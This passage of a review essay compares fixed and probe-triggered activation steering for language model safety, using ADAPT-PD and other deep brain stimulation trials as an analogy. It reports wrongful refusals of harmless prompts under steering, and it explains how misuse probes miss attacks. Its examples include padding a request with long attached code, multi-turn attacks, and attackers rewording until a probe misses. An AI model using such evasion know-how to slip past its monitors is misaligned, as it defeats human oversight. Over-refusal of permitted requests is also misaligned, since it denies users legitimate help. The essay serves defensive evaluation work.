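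Averaged over the four smaller models, two methods that compute the edit from the activation refused more harmful prompts and answered more of the neighbours than CAST, which refused 73% and answered 80%. AlphaSteer refused 80% and answered 90%. AdaSteer, which sets the strengths of a refusal vector and a counteracting vector separately for each prompt, refused 85% and answered 83%. But these two methods lowered MMLU scores by 2.5 to 12 points, while CAST lowered them by at most 3.5. On Llama-4-Scout, AlphaSteer answered only 75% of the neighbours.

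*BarrierSteer* (2026) offers more direct evidence that the form of the edit matters as well as its timing. In tests on Gemma-2-9B, 19.5% of harmful requests succeeded without a defence. Adding a fixed vector whenever a learned detector fired reduced this only to 18.2%, and ablation under the same detector reduced it to 12.5%. When the system instead used the detector to compute a correction for the current activation, no request succeeded. This comparison covers only attack success, not how each edit affected usefulness.

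### A gate on each number in the activation

CAST and DSAS decide when to edit, but once they act they add the whole steering vector. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that this is more than the task requires. Many of the numbers in an activation carry no information about toxicity, and some of those that do may already have a harmless value. Their method, GAPS, therefore gives each number its own gate:

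h′ = h + strength × g × (m ∘ v).

Here g is the gate from CAST or DSAS, m is a list of zeros and ones, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. If v = (1, −2, 0.5) and m = (1, 0, 1), the edit adds (1, 0, 0.5), scaled by the strength and g, so the second number doesn't change.

An entry of m is 1 only if its number passes two tests. The developer runs the first in advance, measuring how well the number alone separates toxic from harmless examples. The number passes if its AUROC is at least seven standard deviations from the 0.5 expected by chance. With 700 examples of each kind, that means below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. The second test runs at every token. GAPS compares the number's current value with two bell curves, one fitted to its values in toxic examples and the other to its values in harmless ones, and edits the number only if the current value is more likely under the toxic curve.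 If the toxic curve has a mean of 2, the harmless curve has a mean of 0 and their spreads are equal, the number passes this test when its value is above 1.

Fereidouni and colleagues tested each method at a range of strengths. They reported the lowest toxicity each method reached while perplexity stayed within 5% of the unedited model's and the probability of correct MMLU answers stayed within 3%.

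| Toxic replies (%) | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| CAST | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| DSAS | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the test that runs at every token. GAPS also helped keep models from discussing harmless topics such as football and babies. On Gemma, mentions of the unwanted topic fell to 65% of their original rate with CAST alone and to 49% with CAST and GAPS. On Qwen, adding GAPS made less difference, lowering the rate from 67% to 61% of the original.

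Fereidouni and colleagues report fixed steering only as curves on graphs. At equal toxicity, CAST and DSAS both had lower perplexity than the fixed edit on both models, which supports the case for triggers. The MMLU results were less clear. The methods performed about equally on Qwen over most of the toxicity range, and CAST did worse than the fixed edit when the researchers steered Qwen strongly away from a topic. They added GAPS only to CAST and DSAS. An edit with a gate on every number might not need a separate trigger, but nobody has shown this.

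### Whether the comparisons are fair

Equal strength isn't equal tuning. In PatchBench, the researchers tuned the strength for the fixed edit and reused it for CAST. A weaker fixed edit would have refused fewer harmless prompts, and CAST might have worked better with a stronger one, so it is hard to know which design this favours. GAPS is fairer in this respect because every method gets its own best strength under the same limits. (Its researchers picked the best strength from the test results themselves, which flatters all the methods a little.)

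Developers can also reduce side effects by choosing the fixed edit more carefully. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and measured changes in behaviours that weren't targeted. It compared a fixed edit chosen only for its effect, another chosen from candidates that barely changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions, and an edit with a CAST-style trigger. The unfiltered edit often had more than twice the side effects of the filtered one. When the target was refusal, the triggered edit had the best trade-off, with as strong an effect as the unfiltered edit and about as few side effects as the filtered one. But because filtering also kept side effects low, comparing the triggered edit only with the unfiltered one would have overstated the trigger's advantage.

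The tests were also easier on the triggers than real use would be. In PatchBench, the prompts used to set CAST's threshold came from the same families as the test prompts. When Siu and colleagues steered against bias, their trigger fired too often because the test prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used for calibration. Bosco and Srinivasan's results on unfamiliar prompts also suggest that triggers may be less reliable in use.

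Two-thirds of the PatchBench prompts are harmful, which is also a far larger share than is likely in use. In a set of 30, the fixed edit correctly refuses about 3.5 more prompts than CAST and wrongly refuses 2.9 more, on average over the four smaller models. The trade-off is much worse if only 1 request in 100 is harmful and the error rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 requests, the fixed edit would then stop about 18 more harmful ones and wrongly refuse about 2,850 more harmless ones, or 160 for each extra harmful request stopped. Most harmless requests look nothing like PatchBench's neighbours, so the true figure could be very different. Still, the extra rate of wrongful refusals would have to fall below 0.2% before they no longer outnumbered the extra correct ones. Whether that many wrongful refusals are acceptable depends on the harm, and they might be if the aim is to prevent help with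 a chemical weapon.

GAPS has a similar problem, because its bell-curve test treats toxic and harmless text as equally likely. In the example with means of 2 and 0, suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If only 1 token in 100 were toxic, a value would have to exceed about 3.3, not 1, for the token to be more likely toxic than harmless. Fereidouni and colleagues note that a developer who expects mostly harmless text could adjust for this, but they didn't test the adjustment.

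Less damage also doesn't prove that the trigger fires at the right moments, because any trigger that skips some edits will avoid some damage, even if it skips them at random. In *VERS*, the model answered 86.75% of questions correctly when a probe controlled the pauses in steering, and 87.75% when steering paused at random for blocks of the same length. The small difference is probably noise, but the probe preserved accuracy no better than random pauses did.

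A fair comparison of the designs would need at least the following:

- Each design gets its own strength, tuned with equal effort, and the results compare harm prevented at equal cost to usefulness.
- The settings then stay frozen. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) takes this approach, testing steering methods at one deployment setting without retuning them for each scenario.
- The harmless prompts include both ordinary requests and ones that sound harmful, from sources that played no part in fitting the probe or its threshold. Separate error rates for harmful and harmless prompts let readers apply their own estimate of how common harm is.
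- The controls include a trigger that fires at random equally often and, if the goal is refusal, a stock refusal whenever the probe fires.
- The tests cover more than general ability. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, recommend also checking closely related behaviours, and whether these hold up under attack.

Automated scoring can also mislead. In Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, an automated judge scored 100% of attacks on CAST as successful, but only about a tenth of the replies were coherent. The edit had made the rest incoherent, and the judge counted them as compliance.

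None of these studies meets the whole standard. Together, they suggest that a strong fixed edit prevents at least as much harm as the same edit applied only when a trigger fires, and sometimes much more, but that it impairs harmless use too much for all but a few products. When the two impair harmless use equally, the triggered edit usually prevents more harm. CAST's result on Gemma in the DSAS experiments is one exception, so the advantage depends on a good trigger.

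### Limits that both designs share

A better trigger can limit the damage from an edit that doesn't fix the problem, but it can't make the edit work. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* reports that, in a test on 300 medical questions, a fixed edit corrected 39 wrong answers but made 63 right ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 8 points. The best triggered versions reduced this loss to about zero, but none reliably improved accuracy.

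Both designs can also weaken safety unintentionally. For example, Goyal and Daumé found that steering to reduce over-refusal can make a model less robust to misuse. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that even a vector for conciseness weakened safety, although correcting the vector consistently reduced the loss. On Llama 3.1 8B, Siu and colleagues' triggered edit to reduce one kind of hallucination also made the model more biased and less likely to refuse harmful requests.

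These side effects may be partly due to the size of the steering vector. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared an effective steering vector with the change that occurs naturally when a model performs a task. They gave the model ten worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, and then a new word. In one version of the prompt the answers matched the questions, and in the other they were shuffled. The natural change is the difference between the final token's activations in the two versions. They added a vector to that token's activation at one layer to restore the right answer on the shuffled prompts.

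| | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of natural change | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of effective steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Ratio | 77 | 26 |
| Effect at full length | 54% | 82% |
| Effect at natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The researchers measured effects relative to a stronger intervention, in which they copied the final token's activations from the correct prompt at that layer and every later one. Copying the natural activation at the single layer achieved less than 2% of that intervention's effect, so the vector didn't work by putting the model into the state it would normally reach. On Qwen, a vector for a different task, scaled to the same length, worked at least as well as the vector for the correct task.

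Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and neither task involves safety. They also edited only one token, and an edit applied to every token may not need to be so large. But Herbster and colleagues' honesty edit on Llama covered every token and was also well outside the normal range. A trigger reduces how often a model runs in such an unusual state, but it doesn't make each edit smaller.

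The right strength also varies with the prompt, and a trigger that always applies the same strength doesn't solve this. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, measured the problem in 1.4 million steered replies from three models with up to 3 billion parameters. The replies covered 50 prompts and 150 target concepts, from emoji use to the persona of a caring peer. Another model labelled each reply as under-steered (the concept was missing), successful, or over-steered (the reply no longer made sense). Averaged over all strengths, only 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded. A tuned edit would do better, because this average includes strengths that were obviously too low or too high. But the useful range of strengths differed widely between concepts and, to a lesser degree, between prompts.

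Fan and colleagues then predicted the outcome from the first few tokens. Their system generates up to six tokens with the edit on, runs the same tokens through the model with the edit off, and compares the activations at several layers. A set of decision trees predicts the outcome from the differences. For difference-of-means vectors, the trees' F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. The trees correctly identified 87% to 93% of over-steered replies, but misclassified 20% to 37% of successful attempts as under-steered.

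Fan and colleagues mainly propose using their prediction to find the right strength with less computation. By trying only the 20 most promising strengths for each prompt and stopping at the first success, they achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating 11% as many tokens. A deployed system could probably use the same prediction as a safety check, withdrawing or weakening an edit that is about to ruin a reply before the user sees it. This check would help fixed and triggered edits equally, and would make either one a closed loop. Nobody has yet tested this on refusal or honesty, where success may be harder to recognise than the presence of an emoji.

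## What trials of adaptive brain stimulation found

Parkinson's disease is a good test of whether treatment should follow the patient's state, because the symptoms change through the day. Patients move fairly easily while a dose of levodopa is working (an "on" period), but slowness and stiffness return when it wears off (an "off" period). Too much levodopa or current can cause involuntary movements, called dyskinesia. Home trials therefore often measure good time, the hours a day that a patient spends "on" without troublesome dyskinesia. A constant current will probably be too weak at some hours and too strong at others, so adaptive DBS should in theory give more good time with less energy.

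### Early studies in the laboratory

The first comparisons of adaptive and continuous stimulation lasted minutes. *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a protocol in which each setting ran for at least five minutes before an examiner scored the patient's movement. Adaptive stimulation was on for less than half as long as continuous stimulation. It improved motor scores by 66% in unblinded ratings and by 50% in blinded ones. Expectation may explain some of that difference, but the two figures also cover slightly different symptoms, because the blinded experts worked from video and left out rigidity.

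Bocci, Prenassi and colleagues (2021), in *Eight-hours conventional versus adaptive deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, ran a longer test on eight people who had received their electrodes five days earlier. The patients had eight hours of continuous stimulation on the first day and eight hours of adaptive stimulation on the second, while taking levodopa and moving around as usual. Motor scores improved by 47% with adaptive stimulation and by 33% with continuous stimulation. In the six patients with comparable measurements, adaptive stimulation delivered 43% less energy.

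Everyone received the treatments in the same order, because the researchers needed the first day's data to calibrate the adaptive setting. The fixed order matters most for dyskinesia, where the average score was 1.57 with adaptive stimulation and 2.79 with continuous. Before any stimulation, the scores were 1.67 on the adaptive day and 2.50 on the continuous day. That starting difference wasn't statistically significant, but it was about two-thirds as large as the difference under stimulation. The continuous setting was also a rule of thumb, 20% below the voltage that caused side effects, and had not been refined over months.

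Koeglsperger and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 19 studies, each with fewer than 15 patients, which estimated that adaptive DBS improves motor symptoms by about 34% and uses about 55% less energy than continuous DBS. Pooling small studies doesn't remove biases they share, such as short sessions and hastily chosen constant settings, so these figures would make a very strong case for adaptive DBS only if they also held in daily life.

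### Two small trials at home

In the most encouraging home trial, which was also one of the smallest, four men each received both kinds of stimulation in a blinded, randomised crossover (*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, 2024). Their motor symptoms and quality of life were better with adaptive stimulation. According to UCSF's *Taming Parkinson's Disease with Intelligent Brain Pacemakers* (2024), adaptive stimulation reduced their most bothersome symptoms by 50%.

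An earlier report on three patients, *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2023), describes the method. Clinicians had optimised the continuous settings for 11 to 31 months, so these were a strong baseline for the adaptive settings. The researchers then searched each patient's recordings for the signal that best predicted symptoms during stimulation. Beta power tracked symptoms reliably at home in only one of five brain hemispheres. A faster rhythm, at 65 to 70 Hz, predicted symptoms better. It is strong when the patient is prone to excess movement, so the controller lowered the current when the rhythm was strong and raised it when the rhythm was weak.

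The patients alternated between the two settings in random blocks of several days, spending about a month on each in total. On adaptive stimulation, all three spent less time with their most bothersome symptom, and none had more trouble with the opposite symptom (for example, dyskinesia in a patient whose main problem was slowness). Two of the three also reported a better quality of life. None noticed unusual sensations as the current changed, which makes it more likely that the blinding worked.

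In this trial, adaptive stimulation used about 15% more energy than constant stimulation during waking hours, because the patients spent three-quarters of that time at the higher current. Their constant settings had apparently been too weak for much of the day. Whether adaptive DBS saves energy therefore depends on whether the constant setting was too strong or too weak.

Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, tested a commercial device that follows beta power, which is closer to what most patients would receive. Eight patients took part, and those who completed the set-up rated their symptoms at home for about two weeks on each setting, knowing which one was on. Average well-being rose from 5.92 to 6.73 points, and movement improved slightly, though the change was not quite significant. Well-being improved significantly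 in three patients. Dyskinesia became significantly worse in two patients and better in one.

Patients made an average of 7.8 clinic visits before they found a satisfactory adaptive setting or gave up. One patient stopped because the visits seemed too burdensome for the likely benefit. Another went back to continuous DBS because of persistent trouble with walking, despite reporting better well-being on the adaptive setting. The other six stayed on adaptive DBS. The trial had no blinding or random order, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the controller and how much from the extra attention.

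### The design of ADAPT-PD

ADAPT-PD enrolled 68 patients in the US, Canada and Europe who were already stable on continuous deep brain stimulation. Its main results appeared in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025). Patients first spent about 30 days on their usual continuous setting. Clinicians then took up to 60 days to adjust the adaptive settings. Finally, patients who could tolerate both adaptive modes, single threshold and dual threshold, spent 30 days in each.

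The trial randomised only the order of the two adaptive modes, and patients didn't know which of the two they were using. Everyone had continuous DBS first and knew when adaptive DBS began, so the comparison of adaptive with continuous stimulation was open-label and not randomised.

The goal was also modest, requiring only that at least half of the patients in each mode lose no more than a set amount of good time compared with continuous DBS. The investigators originally set this limit at one standard deviation and later added a limit of two hours a day. Under the two-hour limit, 91% of patients succeeded in dual-threshold mode and 79% in single-threshold mode, but a patient who lost an hour and three-quarters of good time every day would have counted as a success. The trial therefore met its goal without showing that adaptive DBS is better than continuous DBS.

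### What ADAPT-PD found

The table combines the trial's results with figures from three other accounts. *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement* is a conference abstract by the lead investigator, Bronte-Stewart, and *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)* is a summary by Medtronic, which makes the device. The counts of patients who did better and worse come from Koeglsperger and colleagues.

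| Compared with continuous DBS | Dual threshold | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients evaluated | 40 | 35 |
| Met the goal, two-hour limit | 91% | 79% |
| Average change in good time per day | +1.4 hours | +0.6 hours |
| Standard deviation of that change | 3.0 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Patients who did better | 22 | 13 |
| Patients who did worse | 13 | 16 |
| Mean energy delivered (Medtronic) | −13% | −15% |
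| Median energy delivered (Bronte-Stewart) | −11% | −13% |
| Median battery life per year (Medtronic) | +5% | −4% |

The average gain in dual-threshold mode was statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.5 hours. But individual results varied by much more than the average gain, and about a third of patients did worse. In single-threshold mode, the average rose even though more patients did worse than better, probably because a few patients had large gains.

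Medtronic considers a change of more than an hour clinically meaningful. Koeglsperger and colleagues place the gain near the lower end of what patients would find worthwhile, whereas starting DBS or another device-based treatment often adds three to five hours. They also suggest, from clinical experience, that reprogramming continuous DBS often brings gains about as large as adaptive DBS did. Clinicians had up to two months to tune the adaptive settings, while the continuous settings stayed as they were, so the trial can't separate the benefit of feedback from that of a fresh round of tuning.

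The energy savings were small, and the published figures differ partly because some are means and others medians. The journal article reports only one change from continuous DBS, a 15% mean reduction in single-threshold mode. Delivering less energy to the brain doesn't guarantee longer battery life, because recording brain activity also uses power, adding up to about 15% to consumption according to Koeglsperger and colleagues. This may be why battery life fell slightly in the mode with the larger saving.

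During the evaluation phase, 13 of 45 patients had side effects from stimulation, none of them serious. Patients had more trouble during the set-up phase, when Parkinson's symptoms worsened in about 23% of patients and dyskinesia in about 25%, though reprogramming resolved all but one of the side effects.

It is also unclear whether the timing of the stimulation caused the gains. Herrington, Beudel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Clinical and Neurophysiologic Predictors of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Response*, analysed 60 participants and found that average daytime current fell in both modes. The size of the fall was almost unrelated to the change in good time, with correlations of 0.08 and −0.04. So patients could do well on less current, but a constant current at the lower level might have worked as well. ADAPT-PD didn't include that control, or one in which the current changed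 at random. Bocci and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study in which adaptive stimulation beat random intermittent stimulation, but that study measured patients at only one point in time.

### Patients who dropped out, and those who stayed

Of the 68 patients enrolled, 57 had a usable brain signal while on medication. Clinicians tried to set up adaptive DBS in 52 and found at least one workable mode for 45. Only 30 tolerated both modes. The results therefore describe the two-thirds of enrolled patients for whom clinicians could get adaptive DBS to work. The share may be lower among patients in general, because some centres had looked for a suitable signal before asking patients to join. Koeglsperger and colleagues cite a study of recordings made during surgery that found beta activity on both sides of the brain in only 47% of 91 patients, although surgery can temporarily suppress the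 signal.

This selection affects Medtronic's report that 98% of patients preferred adaptive DBS. The figure is based on 44 of 45 patients choosing to stay on it after the evaluation phase, and those 44 were 65% of everyone enrolled. When asked directly, "more than two-thirds" of participants expressed a strong or moderate preference for adaptive DBS, according to a passage from the journal article quoted by HMP Global Learning Network.

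Even these preferences are hard to interpret. Patients were nearly as likely to choose an adaptive mode that had reduced their good time as one that had increased it. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that patients who chose it despite losing good time may have valued something the diaries didn't measure, such as steadier symptoms or a greater sense of control. They also warn that patients who know they have a new treatment may expect to feel better, and that this expectation can influence diaries and clinicians' ratings as well as preferences. Quality-of-life scores didn't change.

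Medtronic acknowledges that the trial can't establish superiority, but the trial was still enough to bring the technology into ordinary care. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's adaptive feature in February 2025 (BCI, Decoded, 2026, *Neurotech has a timing problem*), and Florin and Kühn (2026) describe adaptive deep brain stimulation as part of routine clinical practice.

### Blinded trials disagree

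Blinding controls for patients' expectations, but the blinded home trials are very small. Isaias, Marceglia and colleagues, in *Chronic adaptive versus conventional deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2025), tested 15 patients with a device that adjusted the current every minute in proportion to beta power. In hospital, with one day on each setting, adaptive and conventional stimulation improved movement equally, although dyskinesia was milder with adaptive stimulation. At home, with two weeks on each, 80% of patients did better on adaptive stimulation, and the same share chose to keep it before learning which setting was which.

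Hashimoto, Tanimura and Yako (2025), in *A Double-Blind, Cross-Over Pilot Study Comparing Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)*, found the opposite in nine patients who spent a month on each setting. Compared with the month before surgery, daily "on" time rose by 2.9 hours with continuous DBS and 1.4 hours with adaptive DBS, and eight of the nine patients gained more with continuous DBS. The researchers set the adaptive current equal to the continuous current or 20% lower, so the controller could apparently lower the dose but not raise it, which would put it at a disadvantage in patients who sometimes needed more.

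*Chronic adaptive versus conventional DBS response patterns in Parkinson's disease* appears to analyse the same trial with different statistics, and finds no significant difference. It estimates a 29% probability that continuous DBS has a clinically important advantage in "on" time. In a trial of nine patients, the choice of analysis can evidently change the conclusion.

Cui, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, followed one patient through four weeks of adaptive stimulation and four weeks of continuous stimulation. A clinical examination at the end of each period found similar symptoms, but a daily 30-second finger-tapping task showed a difference. The patient's right hand scored 81 on average with adaptive stimulation and 76 with continuous, and tremor appeared in 7% of tests with adaptive stimulation and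 28% with continuous. The left hand, controlled by the side of the brain that received continuous stimulation throughout, didn't change. A result from one patient is weak evidence, but frequent objective measurements could reveal differences that a single examination misses.

Faster controllers might help more with symptoms that change within seconds. Louie, Balakid and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease*, synchronised the current with patients' steps. Three patients tried two adaptive patterns and continuous DBS at home for 8 to 10 days each, without knowing which was on. One pattern raised the current from half to full strength while the opposite leg swung forward, and the other lowered it then.

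Patients reported fewer falls with the rising pattern than with continuous DBS, but this result comes from only two people, because the third never fell. Freezing episodes didn't decrease overall, and patients reported more stiffness with both patterns. The falling pattern lengthened strides more than the rising pattern did but didn't significantly reduce falls, so timing may matter. The right change in stimulation may also differ from person to person. In another small walking study, discussed in Stimulating Brains' *Making DBS Respond to Everyday Movement*, some participants benefited from more stimulation and others from less.

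These five blinded home comparisons, including the four-patient trial that used the faster brain rhythm, cover only 32 patients. They suggest that adaptive DBS can help some people considerably, but they don't establish that it works better on average than well-tuned continuous DBS.

### From the laboratory to the home

The energy saving shrank most clearly, from about 55% in the pooled small studies to 43% in Bocci and colleagues' eight-hour sessions and 11% to 15% over a month at home in ADAPT-PD. Koeglsperger and colleagues consider the ADAPT-PD figures more realistic. The clinical benefit is harder to compare because the early studies used examiners' scores and ADAPT-PD used diaries. Still, the 34% improvement in symptoms in the early studies seems much more impressive than the 1.4 hours of good time that ADAPT-PD added to about 12.

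Part of the reason is probably that the continuous DBS used for comparison had become better tuned. Patients in ADAPT-PD had received their electrodes more than three years earlier on average, so their doctors had had plenty of time to find a good constant setting. The control signal also behaves differently in daily life. *Chronic Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Personalizing Therapy Based on Parkinsonian State* (Nakajima, Shimo and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient whose signal fluctuated less inside the hospital than outside, so thresholds chosen in the clinic may not suit the home.

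The decline isn't universal, since Isaias and colleagues saw a clearer advantage for adaptive stimulation at home than in hospital. A controller that follows changes over hours has little to respond to during a short, supervised test, so its benefit may appear only in daily life.

### What carries over to language models

The trials suggest that short tests against a weak alternative can overstate the benefit of adaptive control. Many comparisons of steering methods have similar weaknesses. If the pattern holds, the advantage of triggered edits will be smaller in deployment than in published tests. The trials are also a reason to report how many individual cases got worse, because an average improvement can hide many of them.

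Other findings transfer less well, partly because adaptive DBS usually makes small adjustments around a dose that already works. In Busch and colleagues' patients who stayed on the adaptive setting with the same electrode contact, the current ranged on average from 1.71 to 2.28 milliamps, compared with a constant 2.04 before, so even the lowest setting delivered more than 80% of the usual current. A triggered edit to a language model typically goes from nothing to full strength, so a missed detection leaves the model with no correction. The closer equivalent of adaptive DBS would be a weak edit that is always on and becomes stronger when a probe detects risk. The DBS trials therefore provide little evidence about whether to apply a full edit or none.

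Patients can also notice when the controller is wrong. In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a patient who had long promoted the technology describes weeks in which his device often dropped to its lowest current because it couldn't detect a strong enough beta signal. The device responded to the weak signal as if he needed less stimulation. A probe can fail in the same way if it stops detecting a risky state and its score falls. The patient could feel the difference, but someone whose chatbot is encouraging a delusion may notice the problem only after other people do.

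Serious harms from a language model are rarer than Parkinson's symptoms, so an intervention's effect on them is harder to measure. An ADAPT-PD patient who filled in a diary every half hour for three days made 144 entries, many of which could reveal a difference between settings. If a model causes serious harm in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a developer would need to observe about 300,000 conversations without a case to be 95% confident that an intervention had brought the rate below that level. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on test prompts written to provoke the harm, and the results apply to real use only to the extent that the prompts resemble it.

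In another respect, language models are much easier to study. A patient can't live through the same day twice, so even a good crossover trial is affected by changes in sleep, medication and the disease itself. A developer can run a model on identical input with a fixed edit, a triggered edit and no edit, using the same random seed each time. The model has no expectations about which design is better, and nothing carries over from one run to the next. This avoids the main weaknesses of ADAPT-PD with little effort. The method works best for single replies, because in a longer conversation the user's next message depends on what the model has just written. Comparing whole conversations requires simulated users or a randomised trial with real ones.

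Finally, trials of brain stimulation can't show how well either design would withstand deliberate attacks on a model, because patients don't try to defeat their devices. Heartbeats and movements disturb brain recordings by accident, and clinicians can estimate how often this happens. But someone who wants a model to misbehave can try different wordings until the probe misses the request or the edit is too weak, then share the wording that worked. An error rate measured on ordinary users is therefore a poor guide to how often either design will fail against such a person.

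## How often triggers fire wrongly or fail to fire

A trigger can have low error rates and still be wrong almost every time it fires, because risky requests are rare. If 100 out of a million requests are risky, a probe that catches 95% of the risky requests and fires on 1% of the harmless ones will fire correctly 95 times and wrongly 9,999 times.

| | Risky requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
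| Probe fires | 95 | 9,999 |
| Probe doesn't fire | 5 | 989,901 |

The probe fires 10,094 times, and only 95 of those (0.9%) are correct. Catching all 100 risky requests would raise this share only to 1%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to almost 9%.

How much false triggers matter depends on what the system does when the probe fires. If it suspends an account or alerts a human reviewer, 9,999 false triggers may be intolerable. If it slightly alters a reply, they matter much less, and a fixed edit would alter the replies to all 999,900 harmless requests. The choice between the two designs therefore depends more on how the harm from a miss compares with the harm from an unnecessary edit than on how often the trigger is right.

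### When a fixed edit is better

Let p be the share of requests that are risky, t the share of those that the probe catches, and f its false-positive rate. Let e be the chance that the edit prevents the harm, L the loss if the harm occurs, and c the cost of editing the reply to a harmless request. The expected loss per request is then

fixed edit: p(1 − e)L + (1 − p)c

triggered edit: p(1 − te)L + (1 − p)fc.

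The triggered edit prevents a harm only if the probe fires and the edit works, which happens with probability te. Subtracting one line from the other, a fixed edit of the same strength is better if

p(1 − t)eL > (1 − p)(1 − f)c.

The left-hand side is the harm that the fixed edit prevents on requests the probe would have missed, and the right-hand side is the loss from editing harmless replies that the trigger would not have fired on.

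If e is 0.6 in the example above, the fixed edit prevents 3 more harms per million requests (60% of the 5 misses) but edits 989,901 more harmless replies. The fixed edit is better only if L is more than about 330,000 times c. A harm would have to cost more than $3,300 if an unnecessary edit makes a reply worse by the equivalent of one cent, or more than $330,000 if it ruins a reply worth a dollar. The result is very sensitive to c, which few studies of steering try to measure.

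The false-positive rate barely affects this comparison, because 1 − f is close to 1 for any usable probe. It matters more for the choice between a triggered edit and no edit. The triggered edit is better than no edit if pteL > (1 − p)fc, which in this example means that L is more than about 175 times c. When L is between about 175 and 330,000 times c, the triggered edit is the best of the three options. If the probe caught only half of the risky requests, the upper limit would fall to about 33,000 times c.

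The formula leaves out several factors, and they don't all favour the same design. It assumes both edits are equally strong, although a good trigger allows a stronger one. It also treats every unnecessary edit as equally harmful. In practice, false triggers mostly affect people whose legitimate questions sound dangerous, such as security researchers, and a refusal may harm them more than it harms the average user. If a request is unusual enough for the probe to miss, the edit may also work less well on it, in which case the fixed edit has a smaller advantage on missed requests than the formula implies. Error rates can also rise after a model update or under deliberate attack.

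### Misuse probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has published some of the most detailed figures on these error rates. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to distinguish from the questions that programmers and security professionals ask every day.

The probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model. Kramár and colleagues trained them on short prompts and conversations, since the activations for very long prompts would not fit in the memory of their hardware. They then tested the probes on much longer inputs too, including harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of it computer code. The designs differ mainly in how they combine the scores of individual tokens:

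- A linear probe scores every token and averages the scores over the whole prompt.
- A variant of it keeps a running average while moving through the prompt, and reports the highest value that the average reaches.
- An attention probe learns which tokens matter most and takes an average that gives them more weight.
- A rolling attention probe takes such a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and reports the highest one.

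Long inputs can make a probe miss a harmful request or fire on a harmless one. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5 and each token of ordinary text scores −1. A prompt with 20 harmful tokens and 60 ordinary ones averages 0.5, so a probe that averages token scores and has a threshold of 0 fires. If the user attaches 900,000 tokens of code, the average drops to almost −1 and the probe misses the request. A probe that reports the score of its highest-scoring window gives 5 in both cases. But a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of windows, and a single high score among them is enough for a false trigger.

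The table compares these designs with a simpler but far more expensive method, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompt.

| Error rate (%) | Linear, average | Linear, highest running average | Attention | Rolling attention | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False triggers: ordinary short requests | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False triggers: long harmless prompts | 0.5 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
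| False triggers: harmless security questions | 11.4 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| False triggers: harmless security conversations | 8.2 | 75.4 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Misses: short attacks | 13.7 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Misses: long attacks | 99.1 | 1.7 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Misses: attacks over several turns | 63.3 | 5.4 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |

The linear probe missed 99% of long attacks and the attention probe missed 88%. A developer who tested only short prompts would have thought the attention probe was about as good as the rolling attention probe. Reporting the highest running average fixed the misses but caused false triggers on 14% of long harmless prompts and three-quarters of harmless conversations about security. The rolling attention probe largely avoided both problems, although it still missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns.

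An attention probe trained on long prompts also missed few long attacks (1.3%), but training it cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. The best design performed about as well as the rolling attention probe. It triggered wrongly on fewer ordinary requests (0.1%) but missed slightly more short attacks (9.7%).

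The rolling attention probe's results on short prompts are close to the invented ones at the start of this section. If 100 of a million requests were attacks, the probe would catch 91 and fire on about 7,000 harmless requests, so about 1.3% of its triggers would be correct. With e at 0.6 again, a fixed edit would be better only if L were more than about 190,000 times c. For attacks over several turns, which the probe misses more often, L would have to be more than about 63,000 times c.

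These rates are for attackers who don't adapt to the defence. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt, a problem that remains largely unsolved.

### How the choice of threshold moves the errors

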